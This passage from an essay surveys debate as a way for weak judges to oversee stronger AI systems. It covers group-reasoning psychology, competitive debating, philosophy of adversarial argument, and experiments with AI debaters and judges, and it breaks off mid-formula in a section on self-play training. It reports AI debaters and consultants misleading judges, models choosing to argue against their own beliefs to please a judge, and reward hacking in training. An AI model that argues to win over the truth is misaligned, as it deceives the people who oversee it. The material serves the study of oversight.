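The theorems about judged debate assume that a weak judge can recognise a good point once somebody makes it. Psychologists have tested a similar assumption on people. In a typical experiment, participants answer a question alone, then discuss it in a small group and agree on an answer. The experimenters know the right answer, so they can see whether the group followed the member who had it, the most confident member or the majority.

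### One correct member against the rest

The psychologists Laughlin and Ellis argued in 1986 that the result depends on how far anyone can demonstrate the right answer. An "intellective" task, such as a sum, has a demonstrably correct answer within a verbal or mathematical system. A "judgemental" task, such as deciding how long a prison sentence a burglar deserves, has none. For an answer to be fully demonstrable, four things must hold:

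- The group agrees on a system of concepts and rules, such as arithmetic.
- The members have enough information to work out the answer.
- Members who got it wrong can recognise the right answer when someone explains it.
- The member who got it right has the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

When all four conditions hold, one person who has understood the problem tends to persuade everybody else. Psychologists call this "truth wins", and Laughlin and Ellis found it on mathematical problems. On many other questions with right answers, such as the meanings of words, a lone correct member often fails to persuade the group without an ally. *Group Problem Solving*, a set of university course notes, lists this pattern as "truth-supported wins". On tasks that call for judgement, whichever side has the majority at the start usually prevails.

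The difference is large when the right answer is unpopular. Suppose each person has a 20 per cent chance of being right alone, and everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer. Groups of five would then be right 67 per cent of the time if one correct member is enough to persuade the group, 26 per cent if the correct member needs an ally, and 6 per cent if the majority decides. Discussion more than triples accuracy in the first case and cuts it by more than two thirds in the last. According to *The more the merrier?*, a study of group size, one correct member is not enough when the answer is hard to demonstrate, because members who could not solve the problem may also fail to recognise the solution.

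Groups can also be better at rejecting bad answers than at recognising correct ones. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (1991), Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead compared groups of four with four people working separately on problems that required finding a hidden rule. The groups recognised correct rules only about as well as the second-best of the four individuals, but they rejected implausible rules as well as the best. This makes sense, because one counterexample can refute a proposed rule but no number of examples can prove it. Gettier likewise needed only counterexamples to challenge the definition of knowledge as justified true belief.

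### The Wason selection task

The most dramatic results come from a puzzle that Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Most choose the A, or the A and the 4. The right answer is the A and the 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, and the 4 can't break it whatever letter is on the other side.

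About 10 per cent of people solve this alone. When Moshman and Geil had students discuss it in small groups in 1998, 70 to 80 per cent of them got it right. That is more than "truth wins" can explain. At a 10 per cent success rate, only about 41 per cent of five-person groups will contain someone who has solved the puzzle, so many groups must have found an answer that no member started with. Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), say that this often happens, with several members partly right and the group keeping the parts that survive discussion. They also cite transcripts in which most participants gave up their first answer only after the others had thoroughly convinced them that it was wrong.

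Mercier and Sperber think people reason better in groups because reasoning evolved mainly for persuading others and assessing their arguments. If so, people should look for support for their own side and neglect the objections, which psychologists call confirmation bias, but they should be fairly good at judging what other people say. The bias does limited harm in a disagreement, because each side looks for the evidence that the other ignores. In one study that Mercier and Sperber review, nearly all the mock jurors who had settled on a verdict could find counterarguments when the experimenters presented a different one. But when everyone in a group already agrees, the members give each other arguments that nobody criticises, and their opinions harden.

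This is good news for judged debate, which also relies on opponents to find what an arguer leaves out. The claim about evolution is harder to test than the group results, but the case for debate depends only on the results. A bigger problem is that participants in these experiments usually want the group to get the answer right, whereas debaters in a zero-sum game want to win. *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* describes studies that replaced discussion of the Wason task with competitive auctions, so that participants' interests conflicted. Participants learned as much as people in ordinary groups. The researchers attributed this to the pooling of information and to feedback from the payoffs. But people can learn about the cards from payoffs only if somebody knows which cards are correct, so competition worked there under the same condition as in Go, where there is a known way to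 score the result.

The benefit of group discussion also varies. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and people tend to accept an invalid one if they believe its conclusion, such as "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers". In *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, groups judged syllogisms about familiar facts better than individuals did, but the improvement was modest compared with the Wason results, and discussion reduced the effect of belief only slightly. Audiences usually already have a view on the conclusion of a philosophical argument, so this smaller improvement may be the better guide to how much discussion helps in philosophy.

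### Good arguments and confident speakers

A group might follow its correct member because she has the best argument or merely because she sounds sure. To separate these explanations, Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), gave 42 students in Paris three short puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each student then read a justification written by an earlier participant, with nothing to show how confident its author was. Students with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one in 40 cases and switched in 18 of them. Nobody switched in the 35 cases where a student with the right answer read an argument for a wrong one.

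They then gave 215 people online a harder puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to tell. Of 166 people who gave this wrong answer, 65 changed their minds after reading one argument for the right one. None of the 19 who had understood the puzzle changed theirs. People who felt surer of the wrong answer were no less likely to give it up. When the researchers changed the question so that the same argument was no longer valid, it convinced only one person in 26, so the logic of the argument seems to have persuaded people more than its wording.

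In face-to-face groups, the share of Swiss students with the right answer to this puzzle rose from 22 to 63 per cent. Eleven groups in the analysis had at least one member who had solved it alone, and all eleven adopted the right answer. In five of them, one member with the right answer had faced others who all made the same mistake.

Groups do sometimes follow the more confident person over the correct one. Trouche and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on easy mathematical problems in which the more confident member was wrong in 12 pairs, and seven of those pairs settled on the wrong answer. In their own study of ten-year-olds, only eight of the 13 groups with a correct member followed that member on a problem about a stamp collector, and correctness predicted the result no better than confidence did. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by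 groups*, warn that few researchers had watched groups closely enough to know whether correct members demonstrate their solutions. They found that confidence influenced groups more than correctness, partly because people who alone had the right answer kept quiet when they doubted it. A debate would fix that particular failure by forcing both sides to speak.

This evidence has another weakness, which debate would not fix. The wrong arguments in the printed experiments came from people who had made honest mistakes. Nobody had searched through thousands of wrong arguments for the one most likely to fool a student in Paris, which is roughly what self-play against a judge would do. Nobody abandoned a right answer in any of the 35 cases, but this is much weaker evidence about how people would respond to someone skilled at arguing for wrong answers than about how they respond to honest mistakes.

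### Philosophical questions on both sides of the line

Some philosophical questions meet Laughlin and Ellis's conditions. Whether a conclusion follows from its premises is often one of them. For example, Russell's letter convinced Frege, who had the most to lose, that his system was inconsistent. Newcomb's problem meets most of the conditions. Both sides have all the information, each can follow the other's argument, and they have had decades to explain themselves. But they do not share a standard of rational choice, so neither can demonstrate to the other that its answer is correct.

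Psychologists have treated Newcomb's problem as a task with a correct answer. Trouche and colleagues report that in 1999 Stanovich and West gave participants a series of problems, including Newcomb's, then showed them one argument for the answer that counted as normative and one against it. On most of the problems, more people moved towards the normative answer than away from it. But for Newcomb's problem, someone first had to decide which answer was normative, so movement towards it would be evidence only for people who already agreed with that decision. The study also included base-rate problems, which require combining new evidence with how common something is in the first place. On those, the arguments for the normative answer were no more convincing than the arguments against it. Trouche and colleagues find this unsurprising because experts had long disagreed about the same problems.

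Even the puzzles with clear answers depend on agreement that the experimenters take for granted. One Swiss group had a member who solved the puzzle about Linda, but the group rejected the answer. They argued that "married" and "not married" might not cover everyone, since a widow or someone in a civil union might not clearly fit either description. The researchers called this normatively defensible and left the group out of the analysis. That was reasonable for a study of logic, but a philosopher might find that group's discussion the most interesting. In the Wason task, too, Oaksford and Chater have argued since 1994 that choosing the A and the 4 can be a sensible way to gather information about a rule when vowels and even numbers are rare.

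A question can also have a right answer that nobody present can demonstrate. In a 1993 study by Levin and Druyan, discussion made children worse at a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed, which is how fast something turns. Trouche and colleagues suggest that, given what thirteen-year-olds knew, the better arguments supported the wrong answer. Some philosophical questions may be like this. If so, a contest held now would favour the wrong side even with fair, attentive judges, though the result might change once someone found the missing concept.

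A single dispute can include both kinds of question. In the mere-addition argument, a group of five could quickly agree that B contains more total welfare than A+, because one member who can add would convince the others. Whether adding people with worthwhile lives leaves the world at least as good is much closer to a judgemental task, and the majority would probably decide it. Splitting the argument into parts lets the correct answer prevail on the arithmetic, but the verdict on the whole argument still depends on the part the majority decides.

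### Competitive debating

Debating tournaments use judges to give contested questions a win condition. At the World Universities Debating Championship, each debate has four teams of two speakers, two for the motion and two against. The draw decides the sides, and the teams learn the motion 15 minutes before they start. A panel of judges ranks the teams from first to fourth, voting if they can't agree, and the teams earn three, two, one or no points. The judges also mark each speaker. In American policy debate, each round has two teams of two, and the resolution stays the same for the whole season. Each team supports it in about half of its preliminary rounds and opposes it in the rest.

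Competitive debaters practise for years and become very good at winning. But the verdicts measure how well a team argued, and organisers instruct judges to put aside their own opinions of the motion. Suppose that 100 rooms debate whether to abolish prisons and a team in favour comes first in 52 of them. The organisers would be pleased that the motion was fair to both sides, but they would have learned almost nothing about prisons. If the side with the better case won in every room, they would regard the motion as a bad choice. Organisers therefore tend to avoid questions on which being right is an advantage.

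Some public debates let the audience decide instead, and the scoring rule can matter as much as the speeches. Suppose that during a debate, support for the motion rises from 30 to 45 per cent of the audience, opposition stays at 50 per cent, and the undecided share falls from 20 to 5 per cent. The opponents have more votes, but only the supporters have gained any. Intelligence Squared U.S., an American debate series, has awarded victory to the side that gained the most. Under that rule, a side that starts with nearly everyone's support can hardly win, however good its case.

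Systematic measurements of how often debate judges agree seem to be scarce. They are hard to collect from university panels, which confer before announcing a ranking and so hide any initial disagreement. In the knockout rounds of American tournaments, judges usually vote separately, and split votes of 2–1 or 3–2 are common. Large tournaments sometimes test judges by having them rank the teams in a recorded debate and comparing their rankings with one chosen by senior judges. This can show that a judge applies the same standard as other judges, but tournaments have no known correct answer to check that standard against, whereas researchers running experiments with AI debaters can choose questions whose answers they know.

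### Philosophers on arguing to win

Philosophers disagree about whether contests are a good way to do philosophy. Janice Moulton started much of this dispute with her 1983 essay *A Paradigm of Philosophy: The Adversary Method*. She described a profession that treats exposing a claim to the strongest possible opposition as the only, or at least the best, way to evaluate it. She objected partly because people confuse aggression with competence, and tend to admire aggression in men and dislike it in women. She also thought the method distorts the subject. It suits isolated claims that an opponent can refute with a counterexample, and it favours deductive arguments from premises the opponent will grant. It works badly for whole systems of ideas whose parts make sense only together. Positions that rest on many weak considerations have the same problem in judged debate, where a debater can win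 by refuting a single point.

Moulton also objected to reading Socrates as the founder of the adversary method. She thought he asked questions to shake people out of their assumptions so that they would think for themselves, not to win. She was criticising the method's dominance, and one can accept much of her argument and still think that opposition is useful for finding errors. Laughlin and colleagues' results on induction fit that position quite well, since groups were better at rejecting bad hypotheses than at recognising good ones.

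Andrew Aberdein, a philosopher at the Florida Institute of Technology, took the other side in a presidential address to the Florida Philosophical Association. Aberdein (2015) defines winning as convincing the audience, and assumes that one side of a philosophical dispute is right. He calls winners who are right "real" winners and those who are wrong "mere" winners, and anyone who loses to a mere winner is a mere loser. One of his examples of a mere loser is Aristarchus, who proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun but had little evidence for it, and whose view lost to Ptolemy's. A judge who followed the evidence of the time would have been justified, in one sense, in deciding against him.

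Aberdein rejects the claim, made by some philosophers, that philosophical arguments have no losers because they never end. He replies that many have ended, and that people forget how hard the losers fought. For example, philosophers once argued against votes for women. He follows Williamson in saying that one holdout does not keep a dispute open, and that mathematical models have made some once attractive views about necessity and truth untenable. These cases show that philosophical disputes can have losers, but not that the debates identified them, because the arguments and evidence we use to identify the losers may have arrived long afterward.

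Aberdein's most useful example for self-play comes from the philosopher Daniel Cohen. In the final of a chess tournament, an ageing grandmaster sees that his opponent is about to make a bad move and whispers that she has a stronger one. Cohen uses the story to suggest that sport is a poor model for argument, because an arguer who did the same would be admirable, even though the whisper is terrible chess. Aberdein thinks it shows something narrower. Chess has no truth beyond the result, so every winner is a real winner and the grandmaster gives up something of value. An arguer who corrects his opponent's mistake gives up only the chance to be a mere winner, which he shouldn't want. AlphaZero could safely train on results because all its wins were real. A debater that trains on a judge's verdicts receives the same +1 for a real win and a mere win, so training would teach it not to point out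 its opponent's better move.

Aberdein contrasts the grandmaster with an "ignoble engineer" who tries to win engineering arguments whatever the truth. He finds such a person implausible because the others would soon expose him, presumably when the machine failed to work. For philosophy, which has fewer such tests, Aberdein proposes keeping the opposition and encouraging habits such as respect for other arguers and willingness to hear a reply. He describes a man at a 1965 philosophy conference who told the speaker what he should have said, then announced that he would leave without waiting for an answer. Aberdein points out that the man was at his worst when he stopped arguing.

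Catarina Dutilh Novaes, a philosopher and historian of logic, rejects the choice between the two camps. In *Who's Afraid of Adversariality?* (2021), she argues that arguments are and should be adversarial to different degrees, depending largely on whether the parties' interests already conflict. Her book *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* (2020) describes how a mathematical proof can combine opposition and cooperation. A Prover tries to establish a conclusion from premises that a Skeptic has granted, and the Skeptic looks for a counterexample to each step. Both want a proof that is convincing and correct, so a good Skeptic accepts a valid step.

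Judged debate keeps the roles of Prover and Skeptic but removes their shared aim, since the Skeptic gains nothing by conceding in a zero-sum game. This may not matter much in mathematics, because a judge can demand a counterexample and notice when the Skeptic has none. But if the claim is that adding people with worthwhile lives does not make an outcome worse, the Skeptic can keep rejecting it, and the judge has no way to tell whether the Skeptic is being stubborn or has noticed a real problem.

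## Experiments on whether judges pick the right side

Researchers can measure how often judges go wrong by using questions with known answers. Since 2022 they have tested human and AI judges this way on reading comprehension, mathematics and disputed factual claims. In most of these studies, the debaters follow instructions but don't learn from the verdicts, so the judges don't see arguments that training has adapted to them.

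### How the experiments work

A researcher takes a question with two possible answers, one of them known to be right, and assigns each answer to a different debater. The judge follows the debate and picks an answer. Judge accuracy is the share of picks that are right. In OpenAI's proposal the judge is weaker than the debaters, so debaters in these experiments need some advantage. Many experimenters have created one by hiding information from the judge. For example, the question might be about a long story that only the debaters can read, and the judge sees only the passages they quote.

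Researchers then compare the result with judges' accuracy without help and with their accuracy under consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50 per cent of the time, so a judge can only do better by noticing when the consultant is wrong. Consultancy is a sensible model of an adviser whose honesty cannot be verified, but comparing debate with it makes debate look better than comparing it with ordinary advice would. A judge who always believed an adviser who was right 90 per cent of the time would also be right 90 per cent of the time, which is more than human judges achieved in any of the experiments described here.

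### Results from 2022 to 2024

Parrish and colleagues ran early versions of this experiment in 2022 with QuALITY, a set of hard questions about long passages. People who read short arguments for the competing answers did no better than people who read none, whether each side argued once or twice. In 2023 Michael and colleagues ran longer debates and let debaters quote from a passage the judge could not see. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent of the time after a consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in those consultancies to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence, which is harder to do when an opponent can quote it.

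Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in the same kind of experiment. Without the passage or any arguments, human judges were right 60 per cent of the time and weaker AI judges 48 per cent. After a debate, the figures were 88 and 76 per cent. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, judges became more accurate. Adelstein's ladder relies on a gap between recognising and producing good arguments, and this is the best early evidence for that gap. But the debaters were arguing about a text, where a genuine quotation can settle the question.

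Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including some in which the debaters had no private information. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate in those tasks did not consistently beat asking the judge directly, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as the debaters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

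They also cite a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues examined four games where a weaker system oversees a stronger one. For a given gap in skill, debate gave the overseer the best chance of success, but in every game that chance fell as the stronger system improved. Adelstein's ladder would therefore need small steps between generations.

### People and weaker AI models as judges

Philosophers arguing about Newcomb's problem have no hidden passage to quote from, so the experiments closest to their debates are those in which the debaters are more capable than the judge but have no private information. One is a 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, with 507 human participants and eight AI judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false in each pair, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms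 built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things). Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, one arguing for each statement, in three turns each of at most 100 words.

Each topic also had a true general belief and a false one, and about half the judges started out with each. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also think American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market. The judges chose a statement, read one debate about it or questioned one consultant, and then chose again.

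People who read a debate went from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent correct, and people who questioned a consultant went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Part of the improvement after debate may be luck. A person who guesses between two statements is right half the time, so a group of guessers that happened to start at 41 per cent would tend to return to 50 without help. But people who read a debate and then discussed it in a group went from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent, and they had not started below chance. That change was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Together, the two results suggest that the debates helped people, probably by about ten percentage points.

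The judges also had some idea of when they were right. After a debate, 61 per cent of all judgements were correct, compared with 74 per cent of those made with at least 75 per cent confidence. Combining several people's votes and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it. In the Wason card task, by contrast, discussion often produced answers that nobody had started with. The debate may already have given people whatever arguments they would have found by talking.

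The AI judges began with much higher accuracy, probably because the facts were in their training data. These are some of the results for AI judges that the researchers left to their own beliefs, with the human result for comparison:

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
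| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only people, GPT-5.2 and the small open-weight model Gemma-3-4B showed statistically significant changes. The study's title is a little too strong, because one AI judge did improve, though none improved as much as people did. The models had less room to improve, and some were nearly as capable as the debaters.

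Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information she lacks, and less when she has to revise a belief she already holds. If so, debate may be less useful for settling long-running philosophical disputes. Someone who has never heard of Newcomb's problem might learn a lot from a debate about it, but one-boxers and two-boxers have disagreed for decades and already know each other's arguments.

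To test how prior beliefs affect AI judges, the researchers wrote either the true or the false general belief into the judge's instructions. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent with the true belief and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent with the false one, so each version moved slightly further towards the belief it had started with. Other models behaved differently, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the false belief rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent. These figures may partly measure how closely the judges followed instructions, because the judges were told to answer from their assigned perspective but also to change their answer if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

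The researchers also set up panels of AI judges, which are relevant to Adelstein's idea of trusting different systems where they converge. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges who started out right gave up the right answer in 16.5 per cent of cases, while minority judges who started out wrong adopted the right answer in 8.6 per cent. In panels that mixed models from several companies and gave them different personas, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. Agreement was therefore poor evidence of the right answer among copies of one model and better evidence in the mixed panels, though the design doesn't separate the effect of mixing models from that of mixing personas.

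### Five copies of a model checking mathematics

A more elaborate kind of debate did much better in mathematics. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, describe a system that turns competition problems into programs that generate new problems and compute their answers. For the harder new problems, a model checks whether the computed answer looks right. In a side study, the researchers tested whether several models debating would check answers better than one model, using 195 proposed answers to 58 hard problems in algebra, number theory and combinatorics. Each problem had one right proposed answer and two or three wrong ones, for a total of 137 wrong answers.

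The single judge, GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting, was right about 73 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 70 per cent it would have scored by rejecting every answer. Debate raised accuracy to about 88 per cent. The average number of wrong answers accepted per run fell from 24.7 to 3.0, and the number of right answers rejected fell from 27.7 to 21.0.

This was not judged debate, however. Five copies of GPT-5.2 each had a role, such as checking whether a theorem applied or solving the problem independently. They answered one another's objections and voted for up to five rounds, and the system accepted an answer if at least three copies found that the evidence supported it. No copy had to defend an assigned side or gained anything by winning, and the copies that debated were also the judges.

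The method also used up to 25 model calls per answer, while the single judge used one, so Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain to both the exchange and the extra calls. A fairer comparison would take a majority vote over 25 separate attempts by the single judge. If that did as well, the gain would not have required an exchange between copies.

As in Laughlin and colleagues' experiments with human groups, debate helped mostly with rejecting wrong answers. It removed 88 per cent of the false acceptances but only 24 per cent of the false rejections. Some of the right answers had solutions that were very difficult to check, and others met mistaken objections. A true philosophical position with a long and difficult defence might fail in the same way.

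In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers who disagree work together, instead of competing, to reduce their disagreement to simpler claims that a weak judge can check. The paper reports that judge accuracy rose by 12.9 per cent on average and by as much as 27.5 per cent under some conditions. This suggests that the benefit of debate may come from finding the point of disagreement, which doesn't require a winner. In the mere-addition argument, though, the advisers would probably trace their disagreement to the simple claim that adding people with worthwhile lives can make an outcome worse, which the judge has no way to check.

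### Disputed claims about COVID-19

Most people have opinions about religion or abortion before they hear a debate, but not about the plot of a story they haven't read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested debate on a subject that many people have strong views about. It used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that home-made cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical masks. The correct answers came from experts who had compared each claim with scientific journal articles. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. One copy of GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another argued that it was false. Both copies had access to relevant sources, and the judges could question them.

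Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy barely changed it (61.4 per cent before, 60.0 after). Mainstream and sceptical judges began almost equally accurate, presumably because a general attitude to the pandemic doesn't determine what someone thinks about cloth masks. Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent and raised sceptics' from 59.3 to 64.3 per cent. The gap between debate and consultancy was therefore 15.2 points for mainstream judges and a statistically insignificant 4.7 for sceptics.

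The consultancy results show how easily one skilled adviser can mislead people. In 140 sessions, the consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, and about half of those judges switched. Nobody gave up a right answer in the comparable puzzle experiments by Trouche and colleagues, but the wrong arguments there were honest mistakes, whereas GPT-4o was told to persuade. Readers could also check the logic of a puzzle themselves, which few can do with a claim about airborne particles. Consultants were nevertheless more successful when they were right, changing the minds of about 75 per cent of the judges who had started with the wrong answer.

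Adding an opponent kept many judges from abandoning the right answer. Among mainstream judges, 22.9 per cent of consultancies ended with a switch from the right answer to the wrong one, compared with 8.6 per cent of debates. Debate was not clearly better at correcting judges who were confidently wrong. Among those who had been at least 70 per cent sure of the wrong answer, about a third changed to the right one after a debate and 42 per cent did after a consultancy, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who are confident of a mistaken philosophical view may be just as hard to persuade.

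Rahman and colleagues also compared confidence with accuracy using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). Judges scored 0.335 after consultancies and 0.231 after debates, where lower is better. Always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25, so the judges' confidence carried little information even after debates.

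The style of the arguments did not reveal who was right. Two AI models classified the persuasion strategies in the transcripts. Debaters relied mostly on evidence that conflicted with the other side's claims, and they seldom told stories or appealed to emotion. Consultants and debaters who were wrong encouraged the judge to think critically more often than those who were right, so a judge who favored the more reasonable-sounding side would sometimes have picked the wrong one.

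AI judges did better here when they imitated people. As an ordinary judge, GPT-4o was right in 69.8 per cent of debates, close to the 70.1 per cent for human judges. It was right in 78.5 per cent when its instructions described a participant's background and beliefs and the debaters knew that description. Nobody has explained well why GPT-4o judges claims more accurately when playing someone with strong opinions. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, AI judges with assigned beliefs did no better than people.

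### Moral questions with no answer key

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on questions much closer to philosophy. They collected 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions, including whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. These have no ground truth, so the researchers could not measure judge accuracy and instead measured the debaters' own opinions.

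The researchers tested the claim in OpenAI's 2018 proposal that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Earlier experiments had treated the debater with the wrong answer as the liar, but a debater who believes a wrong answer is not lying. To find out what each model believed, the researchers asked it every question five times, took its most common answer, and then asked the question again in different words. They discarded every question on which any of the four models changed its answer after rewording, which left 145. The models debated these questions, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner.

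All four models won more often when they defended their own answer. A different model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without knowing who believed what. It consistently rated arguments against the arguing model's own belief as clearer and more relevant, and found that they tended to include more evidence. Greater persuasiveness therefore did not go with higher argument quality, at least as these two judges measured them. Carro and colleagues (2025) point out that lying takes people more effort and often makes them tell longer and more elaborate stories, which can look like quality, but add that AI systems may work quite differently.

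They take the win rates as support for the claim that lying is harder, but a simpler explanation is that the judge often agreed with the debaters before the debate began. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and those in this study shared some clear preferences. For example, whenever keeping a promise required breaking the law, they all sided with the law. If the judge had the same preferences, a debater defending its own belief was usually defending the judge's belief as well.

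The verdicts fit this explanation. When debaters spoke simultaneously, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, with different models arguing and in different orders, and on average 84.5 per cent of the verdicts favoured the same answer. With 24 coin tosses, the more common side would average about 58 per cent. The researchers think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. But one side may have had the better case on most questions, and nobody can rule that out without an answer key.

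Two other results affect how much we can trust such verdicts. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke last in nearly every pairing of models. And when the researchers told a model that its judge had a personality at odds with the model's own belief, the model often chose to defend the answer it did not believe. The models did this without any training on verdicts, and training them to win would probably make them do it more.

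### AI systems that out-persuade experts

People may judge moral arguments differently from how Claude 3.5 Haiku does. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far AI systems can move human opinion. Several thousand people each rated how much they agreed with a position on British policy, from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a human or AI persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, with nobody arguing for the other side, and rated the position again.

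The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours and could win up to £1,000. Their conversations raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any stage of their earlier conversations. These debaters improved by one point, which was not statistically significant.

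The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters vanished. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had made things up.

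If a judge cannot recognise false claims, a debater has little reason to avoid them unless an opponent can expose them. Debate is meant to provide that opponent, but this study had none, so it doesn't show that debate would fail. Two AI debaters would also be equally fast, so neither could gain an advantage by making more claims, and a word limit, such as the 100 words per turn in the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, restricts how many claims the judge has to consider. But when one side says that a claim is false, the judge still needs a source to look at or a calculation to repeat to decide who is right, and debates about values may not offer either.

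Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This is a problem for Carlsmith's reply, which relies on people's considered views being fairly stable. A judge gives her verdict at the end of the debate, when the effect is strongest. If she would mostly return to her earlier opinion within a year, her verdict reflects a temporary opinion. But the participants may have forgotten good arguments as well as bad ones, so the opinion they returned to was not necessarily more considered.

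### From known answers to philosophy

A judge who is right in 70 per cent of 1,000 test debates may have a 70 per cent chance on every question. But she could get the same score if half of the questions depended on something a debater can show her, such as a quotation or a sum, and she was right on 90 per cent of those but only 50 per cent of the rest, which depended on judgement. The first kind of judge would be useful for philosophy, but the second would be useful only for the parts of a philosophical dispute that depend on facts or logic.

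Researchers could measure each kind of test question separately, but this would only partly solve the problem. A question gets into a test because somebody has settled it, usually by reading a text, running a study or working through a proof. Questions that depend entirely on judgement are the least likely to have an answer key. Shulman's plan has the same difficulty.

Settled philosophical questions would make a better test if the judges did not already know the answers. One could ask judges who have never studied logic whether Frege's system was consistent, or show them the definition of knowledge as justified true belief and have one debater look for counterexamples. High accuracy would be evidence that debate helps people with philosophy. But these questions were settled partly because someone found a contradiction or a counterexample, which is easy to show to a judge. No one has found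 an argument of that kind that settles Newcomb's problem, which has been debated since 1969, so we could not tell from a judge's record on the settled questions how far to trust her on Newcomb's problem.

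## Experiments that train models by debating themselves

Self-play would train debaters on the judge's verdicts, but most of the experiments on judges did not. Researchers have tried this kind of training on reading comprehension and mathematics, where an answer key shows whether a model is getting better at answering the questions or only at winning debates. Others have trained language models on games that a program scores, so no judge is needed.

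### From a verdict to a reward

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one of Google's Gemini models to debate mathematics problems against itself. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdict supplies the reward. The same model plays Alice, who proposes a solution, and Bob, who criticises it. Training repeats three steps:

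1. Sample a debate. The model reads a problem with instructions for Alice's role and writes a solution, picking each word at random according to its own probabilities. It then reads the problem and the solution with instructions for Bob's role and writes a critique.
2. Score it. A weaker model reads the exchange and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. Its verdicts vary, so it votes eight times. If six votes favour Alice, her reward is 6/8 = 0.75 and Bob's is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.
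3. Update both sides. The model writes several versions of the same turn, and each version leads to its own verdict. Training makes the versions that earned more than usual slightly more probable and the others slightly less. Half of the training goes to Alice's turns and half to Bob's.

Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm for the third step, but a common rule changes the model's parameters θ in the direction

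(R − b) ∇ log π(τ)

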